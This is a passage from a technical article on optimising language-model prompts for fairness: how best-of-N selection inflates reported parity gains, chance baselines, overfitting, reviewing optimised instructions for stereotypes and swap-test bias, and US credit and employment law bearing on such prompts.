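
The correlation is high when candidates give nearly the same predictions. In Marchenko and Somov's experiments, optimised prompts disagreed with the seed prompt on only 4 to 9 per cent of test examples. A successful fairness instruction has to change more than that. For example, raising the women's rate from 0.18 to 0.32 means changing the prediction for at least 14 per cent of women. If candidates change the predictions for different women, their errors will be less closely correlated, and chance will have more influence on which candidate wins.

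Sharing examples also doesn't remove the error common to all candidates. This error largely cancels when a team compares the winner with the seed prompt on the same people, but it remains in the winner's own ratio.

### When the test set picks the winner

Cherepanova and colleagues chose prompts partly by their parity on the test set, because the 50 labelled examples they had were too few to measure it. Measuring parity doesn't require labels, so a team can measure it directly on the people it is about to classify.

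That is a good defence when those people are the only ones who matter. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applications for this year's training scheme and will use the prompt once, on these applicants only. The employer can count the shares of women and men that each prompt selects, rather than estimate them for a wider population. Choosing the prompt with the most equal shares then involves no sampling error, provided the model gives the same answers when the employer runs it again.

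The defence fails if the employer will use the same prompt next year. The 1,000 applicants are then a sample used to estimate the ratio for future applicants, and the winning prompt's ratio is likely to be too high for the reasons above. Cherepanova and colleagues recommend methods for practitioners to use on their own data, so most readers will take the parity figures as estimates of what the prompts will do on new data.

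The team could have chosen prompts by their parity on one unlabelled sample and reported their parity on another, which would have solved the problem without extra labels. Adult has more than 47,000 records beyond the 1,000 in the test set, and the team used 1,000 unlabelled records to tune soft prompts in the same paper.

How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. These three results come from the same table, and the comments are based on assumed selection rates of around 0.35 for men.

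| Task model and dataset | Ratio before | Ratio after | Could luck explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, Adult | 0.51 | 0.95 | No. The best of 100 equally good, independent candidates would reach about 0.70. |
| Llama 3 8B, Adult | 0.78 | 0.94 | Possibly. With independent errors, luck alone could take the best of 100 this far. |
| Llama 3 8B, New York incomes in 2018 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Easily. The rise is smaller than one standard error. |

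The method therefore seems to reduce large disparities, but its smaller gains are unproven. The accuracy figures are more trustworthy, because the labelled examples used in choosing the prompts were separate from the test set.

### A best-of-36 gain smaller than chance

Marchenko and Somov set out to measure how much of a reported gain comes from this kind of selection. Their measure is worst-group balanced accuracy, not parity, and they studied three tasks:

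- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. The groups are comments that mention one of eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "white".
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another. The groups are ten genres of text.
- Multilingual toxicity asks the CivilComments question in English, German, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic.

The main task model was Gemma 3 12B, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the candidate prompts. Besides ProTeGi and GEPA, the comparison included APE, which asks a model to propose instructions from labelled examples; GPO, which is designed for data that differ from the training examples; two versions of EvoPrompt, which mutates and recombines prompts; and PRIME, an evolutionary search that also chooses which examples to learn from. Not every method was run on every task. Each pool of prompts also included eleven one-line edits of the seed prompt that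 changed only how strict the model should be when unsure, such as "When unsure, prefer 1 (toxic); err on the side of flagging".

A *paired bootstrap* compared every prompt with the seed prompt. A script drew 4,000 new samples from the test examples, with replacement, and scored both prompts on each sample. The spread of the differences in score shows how uncertain the gain is. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because examples on which the prompts agree cancel out. Suppose a new instruction moves 50 of 500 women above the line and 15 below it. The share of women above the line rises by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the two prompts had been tested on different women, the standard error would be about 2.8 points.

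The same resamples give the *chance baseline*, the average gain that the best of $N$ candidates would show if none were better than the seed prompt:

1. For each prompt, subtract its observed gain from its gain in every resample. What is left is pure noise, centred on zero.
2. In each resample, record the largest of the $N$ leftover values.
3. Average these maxima to get the chance baseline. Their 95th percentile is the *noise ceiling*, and the share of them that reach the observed best gain is a p-value.

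The method adapts an existing statistical test, White's Reality Check, and it takes account of the correlation between candidates because every prompt uses the same resamples. These were the results, with gains in percentage points:

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 3,584 | 4,991 | 2,907 |
| Prompts compared with the seed | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
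| Chance baseline | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Noise ceiling | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly more than luck. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 prompts with no real effect would gain on average.

Of the 36 CivilComments prompts, 31 significantly changed the lower of the model's accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, with 14 raising it and 17 reducing it. But no prompt significantly improved balanced accuracy over the whole test, so the prompts mostly traded one kind of error for another. One prompt from APE raised accuracy on harmless comments mentioning Black people by 22 points. It also cut the share of toxic comments in that group that the model caught from 82.4 to 60.8 per cent, so balanced accuracy for the group barely changed, from 67.7 to 67.9 per cent. Someone who measured only false positives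 would have counted this as a large fairness gain.

Marchenko and Somov also checked whether the optimisers were discarding better prompts than the ones they returned. Across 12 runs on multilingual toxicity, the best candidate in a run's archive seemed to beat the returned prompt by an average of 2.1 points. When they picked that candidate on one half of the data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the advantage disappeared (−0.1 points).

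### A real gain that the worst-group score missed

Although selection can exaggerate a gain, comparing worst-group scores can understate one if a different group becomes the worst. In the multilingual test, Amharic had the lowest balanced accuracy with the seed prompt, at 72.1 per cent. A prompt from GEPA raised it to 78.2 per cent, a significant gain of 6.1 points. Under the same prompt, German fell from 77.7 to 74.5 per cent and became the worst language. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was within the range of chance.

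The Amharic gain came mainly from catching more toxic comments. The share caught rose from 60 to 85 per cent, while the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged rose from 16 to 29 per cent. Making the model stricter would also raise both figures, so Marchenko and Somov compared the GEPA prompt with their one-line edits. The best edit wrongly flagged almost the same share of harmless comments (30 per cent) but caught only 76 per cent of toxic ones. The GEPA prompt had therefore improved the model's ability to tell toxic from harmless Amharic comments. Amharic speakers might not welcome the change, though, because nearly twice as many of their harmless comments would be flagged.

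The group to track should therefore be chosen before the search. The gain for the group that scored worst under the seed prompt and the gain in the worst-group score measure different things, so both are worth reporting.

### More groups, fewer detectable gains

Each group contains only part of the test data, so a worst-group score is noisier than a score on the whole test set. On these three tasks, the worst-group score's chance baseline was about three times that of balanced accuracy on the whole test set. It can also be uncertain which group is worst. On CivilComments, comments mentioning white people were the worst group under the seed prompt, but they were the worst group in only 44 per cent of resamples.

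To isolate the effect of the number of groups, Marchenko and Somov kept the MultiNLI examples and predictions fixed and divided the examples into random groups. Of the 22 optimised prompts, 17 showed a significant gain with all examples in one group, but none did with ten random groups. The intervals had widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups, while the average effects stayed the same.

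Checking combinations of attributes can leave too few people in each group to detect a change reliably. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 groups. A test set of 3,000 people would have only 100 in each if the groups were equal in size, but they are usually unequal, so some would have fewer. Testing all 30 for a disparity at once would miss most real improvements. A better plan is to choose a few groups for the main test, report the rest with confidence intervals, and not treat a non-significant result as evidence that nothing changed.

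### Gains that disappeared on other models

The four significant gains mentioned earlier all came from Gemma 3 12B, and Marchenko and Somov could not reproduce them on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. With the seed prompt, these two models were about as accurate as Gemma and did poorly on largely the same groups. The table shows the change for the initially worst group in percentage points, with asterisks marking significant changes.

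| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, first prompt, Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, second prompt, Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, "verbatim" genre | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA, "verbatim" genre | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

Three of the eight results on the other models were significant losses, probably because the prompts corrected errors peculiar to Gemma. A prompt that tells a model to flag more Amharic comments helps if the model was missing too many, but does harm if it was already flagging enough. Luck in the original selection can't explain the losses, because a prompt selected by luck should have an effect near zero on a new model, not well below it.

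Four gains on two tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, but a comparison of all 25 optimised CivilComments prompts also suggests that a prompt's effects depend on the model. The prompts' effects on the weaker of the two classes (toxic or harmless) correlated at only 0.28 between Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, although each model's effects contained almost no measurement noise. Effects on parity ratios may well depend on the model too, since the handwritten fairness instructions that Cherepanova and colleagues tried worked on some models and not on others.

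### Seven checks

Marchenko and Somov turn these findings into seven checks. The first six need only predictions that the team already has.

| Check | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Scores without groups | Whether the prompts change the model's behaviour at all, and whether they improve accuracy over the whole test |
| Random groups | Whether arbitrary groups of the same size give the same result as the real ones |
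| Chance baseline | The number of prompts compared, the chance baseline and the noise ceiling, next to the best gain |
| Stability of the worst group | How often the same group remains the worst when the data are resampled |
| Number of groups | Whether the finding holds with fewer or more groups, and how wide the intervals are |
| Initially worst group | The gain for the group that was worst under the seed prompt, next to the gain in the worst-group score |
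| Another model | The effect of the same prompt on a second task model |

The last check cost Marchenko and Somov less than $2.50 per task. Experience cannot replace running the checks. Before five of their follow-up studies, they wrote down 18 predictions, of which five were right, nine were wrong and four were partly right.

The checks have limits when the target is demographic parity. All three test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative cases in every group, unlike real applicant pools. The bootstrap for the chance baseline also works poorly for candidate prompts with a parity ratio close to 1, because the ratio can't exceed 1. The baseline treats the list of candidate prompts as fixed, so it will underestimate how much of the gain is luck if the feedback during a search comes from the test set. In these experiments, the optimisers had worked on separate data.

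### Do short prompts overfit?

A prompt overfits if it works better on the examples used to find it than on new ones. Mitra and Mahmud (2026) report the most extreme case in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, where they optimised a prompt for deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay under US law. Accuracy on the 64 test questions rose from 68.8 to 73.4 per cent when those questions were kept out of the search, but reached 95.3 per cent when the rewriting model received them as feedback.

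A common mistake is to optimise a prompt on a validation set and report the score from that same set. Across 17 optimised prompts on five benchmarks, Mitra and Mahmud found an average gain of 7.9 points on validation data but 5.2 points on test data, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

Gains measured on very small validation sets are even less reliable. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The winning prompt, chosen from only seven candidates, gained 0.202 on 24 validation tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.079 on 500 new tasks about different topics. Nearly half of the prompt consisted of memorised questions and answers from the training data, yet it gained only 0.090 on the exact questions that it could have memorised.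 Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to choosing the winner by a noisy score on a tiny sample. Scores varied so much between tasks that an average over 24 of them has a standard error of about 0.06.

Testing several prompts on the same held-out data makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used a similar method to rewrite the prompts of three agents that debate whether a source supports a claim. The best of seven alternatives improved accuracy by 5.83 points on 120 held-out items, a net gain of seven correct answers. The gain was no longer significant after Ji corrected for testing seven alternatives. A second run improved accuracy by 5.00 points, so the improvement may be real, but the first result alone could not establish it.

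Prompts can also fit the kind of data they were optimised on and fail on slightly different data. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TextReg* that optimisers keep adding narrow rules, such as one for counting tomatoes as vegetables, which lengthen the prompt and rarely apply to new cases. Their method discourages such rules and improved accuracy on shifted data by up to 11.8 per cent over TextGrad. A one-sentence fairness instruction has little room for special cases, so the risk is probably smaller than in searches that rewrite the whole prompt.

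In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side. They let AI agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets and check each attempt against a validation set, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Scores on separate data closely followed the validation scores throughout. They then compressed each successful strategy into a 32-token prompt and gave it to a fresh agent with no access to the validation set. The new agent came within 5 per cent of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Their explanation is that a short prompt can't contain much information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

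They also tested the opposite case, giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score above all else. These agents overfitted badly at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the score at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64.

The mathematics behind this is simple. If a search can only end in one of $M$ prompts, fixed in advance, then with probability $1-\delta$ every prompt's measured rate lies within

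$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true rate, where $n$ is the number of people. The margin grows very slowly with $M$. For 100 prompts, 500 people in a group and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 9 percentage points.

However, the feedback in an adaptive search could in principle have led to any sentence that the rewriting model can write, not just those on a fixed list of 100. Counting every sequence of up to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 raises the margin to about 50 points, which is too wide to be useful.

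Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) get tighter bounds in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* by giving more weight to natural sentences. Their approach in effect replaces $\ln M$ with $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt before seeing the labelled examples. For "Is this hate speech?", $-\ln P$ was 17.4, compared with about 242 when every 21-token sequence counts equally. With 500 people in a group, a standard bound of this kind gives a margin of about 16 points for such a prompt.

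The search by Madras and colleagues used only 150 to 300 examples. Their best bound guaranteed an error rate below 46.8 per cent, while the measured test error was 11.2 per cent. The guarantee is too loose to be very useful, but the method may still help choose prompts. A longer prompt optimised only for accuracy had the lowest training error (8.7 per cent), but its test error was 14.1 per cent. The differences in test error were within the margin of uncertainty, and none of the results concern differences between groups.

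These findings are compatible. Short prompts have little capacity to memorise data, so validation scores can remain reliable through a long search if the validation set is large. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. With 24 examples, picking the best of even seven prompts can badly inflate the score. Fairness searches tend to resemble the second case, because the relevant sample size is the number of people in the smallest group.

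### Reusing a holdout safely

A team that wants to consult its selection data many times can limit how much it learns each time. Bertran and colleagues tested a version of the *ladder*, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. Each time an agent submitted a model, the only feedback it received was whether the model had beaten the best one so far. On all eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that received full scores.

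One-bit feedback also lets us count every history the search could have produced. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin is between 2.4 and 4.7 points. For a fairness search with 100 rounds, up to ten improvements and 500 people in each group, the same calculation gives a margin of about 19 points for each group's selection rate. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the groups are large, but one-bit feedback is still worth using because it takes almost no extra work. The rewriting model can receive full group rates from the search data, while the script uses the selection data only to decide whether a candidate becomes the new leader.

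### A protocol

The steps below assume two groups and a search for demographic parity, so most of the data need no labels.

1. **Write down the plan.** This should include the fairness measure, the rule for picking the winner, the groups to compare and the smallest gain worth having. In one analysis by Marchenko and Somov, adding a penalty for long prompts to the selection rule cut the share of significant wins on MultiNLI from 75 per cent to zero, with no change in the candidates. A team that is free to change the rule afterwards can therefore change the result.

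2. **Split the people three ways.** The search, selection and test data should contain different people. Related records, such as members of one household or repeat applications from one person, should go into the same part. Lumer and colleagues followed the same principle when they kept each topic in a single part.

3. **Set the sizes by the smaller group.** About 330 women and 670 men may be enough for rough feedback. For the final test, 2,000 people in each group would put a ratio of 0.66 between 0.59 and 0.73. For equalized odds, the same thinking applies to labelled positives and negatives within each group, which is much harder to satisfy.

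4. **Run the search more than once.** Lumer and colleagues ran theirs three times, and the gap between validation and test gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. A single run could have given a very misleading impression of how much the gain would shrink.

5. **Choose from a shortlist on the selection data.** Scoring the ten best candidates on 1,000 new people in each group takes 20,000 model calls. The team should compare the winner's gain with the chance baseline for those ten. If the gain is no larger, there is little reason to use up the test data.

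6. **Test once.** The script runs the seed prompt and the winner on the same test people, which takes 8,000 calls for 2,000 in each group. The report should give both selection rates for both prompts, and a paired bootstrap interval for the gain in the ratio. It should also count the people whose predictions changed. Mitra and Mahmud found a case where a net loss of one correct answer out of 49 concealed 17 changed results. If the winner fails, the team can't try the runner-up on the same test data and still call the result held out.

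7. **Repeat the final test on any other model that may run the prompt.** This includes new versions of the same model. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the team should keep the seed prompt, the winner and a set of unused records for a later check. If the gain does not hold on the new model, the search has to start again there.

When there is too little data for a separate test set, the team can instead report the chance baseline for all the candidates and state that the winning prompt was scored on the same data used to select it. For a fixed batch of people, the final count is exact, but the team should limit its claim to that batch.

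## Reading the winning instruction before using it

A final test can establish a prompt's parity ratio, but not how the task model reaches it. A reviewer can at least read the instruction. For each of their twelve combinations of task model and dataset, Cherepanova and colleagues print the Pareto-optimal prompts with the highest and lowest parity ratios. Several of the highest-ratio prompts would fail a careful review. The lowest-ratio prompts are the most accurate in their Pareto-optimal sets, as measured on 50 labelled examples.

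### Four kinds of instruction

The prompts fall roughly into four kinds. In the table, Coverage is a dataset of New York residents in which a positive label means the person has public health insurance. German Credit is a dataset of bank customers labelled as good or bad risks.

| Kind | Instruction, shortened | Task model and dataset | Ratio without it | Ratio with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Treat sex as a neutral feature | Mistral 7B, Coverage | 0.49 | 0.995 |
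| Neutrality | Consider all relevant factors equally, including savings, job and age | Mixtral 8x7B, German Credit | 0.72 | 0.518 |
| Equal rates | Ensure an equal selection rate for both sexes | Mixtral 8x7B, Adult | 0.51 | 0.994 |
| Equal rates | Ensure an equal probability of the positive label for both sexes | Mixtral 8x7B, Adult | 0.51 | 0.546 |
| Equal rates | Predict with equal probability for both sexes, regardless of other features | Mistral 7B, Adult | 0.36 | 0.308 |
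| Different treatment | Label women "good" at least 10% more often than men in the same type of job | Llama 3 8B, German Credit | 0.80 | 0.950 |
| Different treatment | Give women a 1% higher probability of the positive label | Mistral 7B, New York incomes | 0.86 | 0.861 |
| Other features | Balance the sexes' rates across marital statuses | Llama 3 8B, Adult | 0.78 | 0.999 |
| Other features | Balance the sexes' rates across levels of education | Llama 3 8B, Adult | 0.78 | 0.673 |

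Every kind of instruction includes one that came close to parity and one that left the disparity unchanged or made it worse. Knowing an instruction's kind therefore doesn't help much in predicting its score.

Reading the instruction reveals defects that the score does not reflect. Both printed prompts for Mistral 7B on German Credit begin by telling the task model to "modify the instructions", which is the rewriting model's job. The fairest prompt for Llama 3 8B on New York incomes tells the model to consider work experience and job seniority, but the records have no column for either.

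A few instructions make no sense if taken literally. The fairest one for Mistral 7B on Adult is to base predictions on features that are "statistically independent of both income and gender". Features independent of income can't help predict it, so a model that followed this instruction could do no better than placing everyone below the income threshold, which would be right about 76 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B's accuracy with the instruction was 81 per cent, so it was still using features related to income.

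The marital-status prompt has a subtler problem. Balancing selection rates between men and women within each marital status still leaves a gap overall if married people are more likely to be selected and a larger share of men are married. Suppose that 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are married, and that the model selects 45 per cent of married people and 10 per cent of unmarried people, whatever their sex. It then selects 31 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.55. Llama 3 8B's ratio of 0.999 must therefore have come from something other than balance within each status. The prompt also mentions the effect of marriage on income, which may have led the model to give marriage less weight, but that is a guess.

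### How little the wording explains

The two Mistral 7B prompts for German Credit are nearly identical, and both ask for equal selection rates while keeping the existing risk factors. The prompt that ends by giving slightly more weight to women with similar risk profiles scored 0.993, while the one that gives slightly more weight to men scored 0.817. If women had the lower selection rate to begin with, the first result is unsurprising. The second is harder to explain, because extra weight for men should have widened the gap, yet the ratio was almost the same as with no fairness instruction (0.82).

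Other pairs are more puzzling:

- On Adult, Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.994 when told to ensure an "equal selection rate" and 0.546 when told to ensure an "equal probability" of the positive label.
- On Coverage, Mistral 7B scored 0.995 when told to treat sex as a "neutral" feature and 0.819 when told to treat it as a "protected" one.
- Also on Coverage, Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.999 when told to assign the label "regardless of sex" and 0.989 when told to consider sex as a factor. These are opposite instructions with almost the same result.

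Sampling noise could explain some of the smaller differences, but not the gap between 0.994 and 0.546 on 1,000 people. Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear why a particular instruction gives fairer results.

Asking the task model to explain its decisions is unlikely to show reliably how it made them. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models as CV screeners and found that the models' decisions often diverged from their stated reasons.

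A sensible-sounding instruction can also improve a bias score in a way that a reader wouldn't predict. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave three older models multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions contained enough information to answer, and for others the right answer was "unknown". With one debiasing prompt, Mistral 7B's bias score on the unanswerable questions fell from 3.00 to 0.15, where zero is ideal. But its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 77 to 17 per cent, because it chose "unknown" 77 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed that option, the prompt still cut accuracy from 88 to 66 per cent. The same could happen to a model choosing between two loan labels, which can't answer "unknown" either, so a reviewer should check whether a fairness instruction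 has lowered its accuracy.

The lack of a dependable wording extends beyond tabular data. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested several debiasing prompts on pronoun resolution and question answering, and none reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups.

### Why a model can't apply a rate to one record

Many of the printed instructions specify a rate or a probability. When each call contains one record, such an instruction can only shift the model's predictions by an unknown amount.

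Write $z$ for the log-odds of the positive label, so that the prediction is positive when $z > 0$. Suppose, for simplicity, that a fairness instruction adds the same amount $\delta$ to $z$ for every woman. Her prediction changes only if she was just below the cut-off, so the women's selection rate rises by

$$\Delta SR_w = P(-\delta < z \le 0 \mid \text{woman})$$

If 70 of 500 women are in that band, the rate rises by 14 percentage points. In another pool of applicants, only 15 of 500 women might be in the band, and the same sentence would raise the rate by 3 points. The right value of $\delta$ depends on how many women are near the cut-off and on the men's selection rate, neither of which is in one person's record.

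The word "probability" is also a problem. The script always takes the likelier label, so the model cannot select a person 30 per cent of the time. A model could therefore obey "predict with equal probability for males and females, regardless of other features" only by giving everyone the same label. Mistral 7B did not do this, since its ratio was 0.308.

Exact percentages in an instruction aren't meaningful either. On New York incomes, telling Mistral 7B to give women a probability 1 per cent higher than men's left the demographic parity ratio at 0.861. Its fairest prompt set the figure at 3 per cent, "but not more than 1% greater than the demographic parity ratio", and scored 0.981. That limit has no clear meaning because it compares a probability with a ratio of two rates. A reviewer who approves "3 per cent" is therefore not approving an actual 3 per cent difference in probabilities or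 rates. The instruction also stays the same if next year's applicants are different, so the team has to keep measuring the rates.

### Unequal treatment of similar people

*Individual fairness* is the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. It can conflict with demographic parity, as the two printed prompts for Llama 3 8B on Coverage illustrate.

The fairest prompt, with a ratio of 0.998, tells the model to assign the positive label to men who are unemployed or have lower incomes, and to women who are employed or have higher incomes. According to the task instruction, employment and higher income are signs that a person does not have public insurance. The fairness instruction is therefore consistent with the task instruction for men but contradicts it for women. The least fair prompt tells the model to give men and women with similar incomes and employment status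 a similar chance of the positive label. Its ratio was 0.409, well below the model's 0.73 with no fairness instruction.

An *attribute-swap test* measures this kind of unequal treatment. It uses matched pairs, as described earlier, with a female and a male version of each record. Two numbers summarise the results:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{w} + n_{m}}{n} \qquad \text{net effect} = \frac{n_{w} - n_{m}}{n}$$

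Here $n_w$ is the number of records with a positive prediction only in the female version, $n_m$ is the number with one only in the male version, and $n$ is the total. In this invented example, the test covers 1,000 records:

| Prompt | Positive only as a woman | Positive only as a man | Flip rate | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 8 | 12 | 2.0% | −0.4 points |
| Winner | 90 | 5 | 9.5% | +8.5 points |

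The swap test can show how an instruction works when its wording doesn't make that clear. If the women's selection rate also rose by about 8 points, the winning instruction works mainly as a bonus for being female, even if its wording is "regardless of sex". If the net effect had stayed near zero while the parity ratio improved, the instruction would be working through other columns.

Testing both prompts takes 4,000 calls. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the script should also repeat some unchanged records to measure how often predictions flip by chance. Comparing label probabilities can reveal shifts too small to change a prediction. In the CV experiment, Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally detected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did.

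A prompt can pass a swap test and still lead to unequal treatment of groups through other details. Roy and colleagues changed the names on CVs to suggest different races, ethnicities and Indian castes, and found little or no bias in any of their four models. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the experience and skills in real CVs fixed and changed one signal at a time, such as a name, age group, university, hobby or career gap. Committees of language-model agents then assessed the candidates, producing more than 311,000 records.

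Differences in final hiring outcomes were often modest, but the agents treated candidates less evenly in their notes. They expressed more suspicion about candidates with career gaps and made more sceptical requests for investigation. Averaged over the signals, disparities in the process were 2.7 to 4.7 times as strong as disparities in outcomes. The exact multiples mean little, because they depend on how Zhao and colleagues put very different measures on one scale, and some of those measures rely on keyword matching. A career gap is still worth testing, because childcare is a common reason for one and more women than men take time out for it.

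Failing a swap test doesn't always mean a rule is unjust. If past employers underpaid or under-promoted women, a woman may be more able than a man with the same record, and treating their records identically would perpetuate the old unfairness. But anyone who defends unequal treatment on these grounds should be able to say which columns understate women's abilities. This defence doesn't justify an instruction that reverses the evidence on employment for one sex.

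### Groups that nobody measured

All the parity ratios in these experiments compare women with men. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that optimising fairness along one dimension could introduce or amplify unmeasured biases. This can happen even within a measured group. In the following invented example, a new instruction raises the women's selection rate from 23 to 35 per cent, the same as the men's.

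| | Selected with the seed prompt | Selected with the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 40 married women | 12 | 28 |
| 60 unmarried women | 11 | 7 |
| All 100 women | 23 | 35 |

The parity ratio is now 1, but the rate for unmarried women has fallen from 18 to 12 per cent. Married women account for more than the whole gain.

Combinations of protected attributes carry the same risk. Roy and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models scored CVs with women's names higher and those with Black men's names lower when qualifications were comparable. An audit by sex alone would show that men were at a disadvantage, but not that the disadvantage was greater for Black men.

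To test for this, the script should calculate selection rates, and error rates where labels exist, under both the seed prompt and the winner. It should do so by age, race, marital status and the most important combinations of these. A large fall in any group's selection rate is a reason to investigate, although estimates for small groups are noisy. The test doesn't require putting more personal data into the prompt. For example, the task model received Adult records without a race column, but the full dataset has one, so a script can match each prediction to the person's race afterwards.

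### Rules that rest on stereotypes

Some instructions include a generalisation about a group. In the least fair prompt for Llama 3 8B on New York incomes, the reason given for considering years of work experience is that women tend to earn less because of part-time work, career breaks and occupational segregation. This may be true on average, but it isn't evidence about a woman who has worked full-time for 20 years. The prompt presents the generalisation as a way to select more women, yet the ratio was 0.870, slightly below the 0.88 without it.

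Three edits test whether such a claim affects the predictions:

- Delete the claim and keep the rest of the instruction.
- Exchange the words for women and men.
- Write about five paraphrases with the same meaning.

The script then measures both selection rates under each version. If deleting the claim changes nothing, the team should leave it out. If exchanging the sexes barely changes the rates, the instruction isn't working as its wording implies. If the paraphrases' ratios are as far apart as Mixtral 8x7B's 0.994 and 0.546, the result depends on the exact wording and not on the meaning, so a reviewer's approval of the meaning gives little assurance about the predictions. Testing seven variants on 1,000 records takes 7,000 calls, which is few compared with the roughly 100,000 used in the search.

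Records that contradict the stereotype, such as women with long hours and senior jobs or men with career gaps, are also useful tests. If the instruction lowers predictions for these women, or doesn't lower them for these men, the model is applying the generalisation to people it doesn't fit.

A written rule can reduce stereotyped treatment when it targets a pattern that has been measured. Zhao and colleagues wrote instructions for their hiring agents based on the problems they had found. One instruction required agents to have job-relevant evidence before treating a career gap as a risk. Together, the instructions reduced the combined measure of unfair treatment by 72.3 per cent and changed the overall hiring rate by only 1.86 percentage points.

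### Credit law in the United States

Lenders in the United States face the clearest limits on what an instruction can contain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on bases including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The current rules for applying it are in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation.

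Under the rule, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as a variable, within limits, but no other prohibited basis. An instruction to approve women 10 per cent more often would therefore be very hard to defend, even though its purpose is to reduce a disparity. The German Credit prompt would also be very hard to defend, because every record in it states the customer's sex. Using marital status instead doesn't help, because it is also a prohibited basis. The fairest Adult prompt for Llama 3 8B would be unsuitable for deciding who gets a loan.

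Special purpose credit programmes used to give lenders one possible way to treat groups differently. Lenders could extend credit to people who would otherwise not receive it, and could require participants to share a protected characteristic. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

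The rule is much more lenient toward neutral criteria. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not cover *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone "designed or applied" it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

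That exception could matter for prompt optimisation. Suppose a search produces a neutral-sounding sentence about occupations, and the meta-prompt stated that the purpose was to raise women's selection rate. The search log would then be a record of intent. It is unclear whether a court would treat the sentence as an unlawful proxy, so a lender should get legal advice before running the search.

The rule also prohibits a lender from considering information when it evaluates an applicant if it may use that information only to test its own compliance. Keeping protected attributes out of the records and in a separate file for the auditing script is therefore a sensible minimum. This may not be enough for an optimised prompt, because the group rates shape an instruction that then affects every applicant.

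Lenders still have legal reasons to measure disparities. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some state laws recognise them too. But federal enforcement has weakened. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing these claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

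The credit rule may not last. A lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to set it aside, and two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if the plaintiffs win, the ban on using sex as a scoring variable will probably remain, because the Act prohibits treating applicants differently by sex.

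### Employment law and the European Union

In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts both unequal treatment and unequal effects, known as disparate impact. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims since 1971, although a 2025 executive order makes it federal policy to use such liability as little as possible. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An instruction to favour women in borderline cases closely resembles such an adjustment, whether or not a court would class a prompted model as a test.

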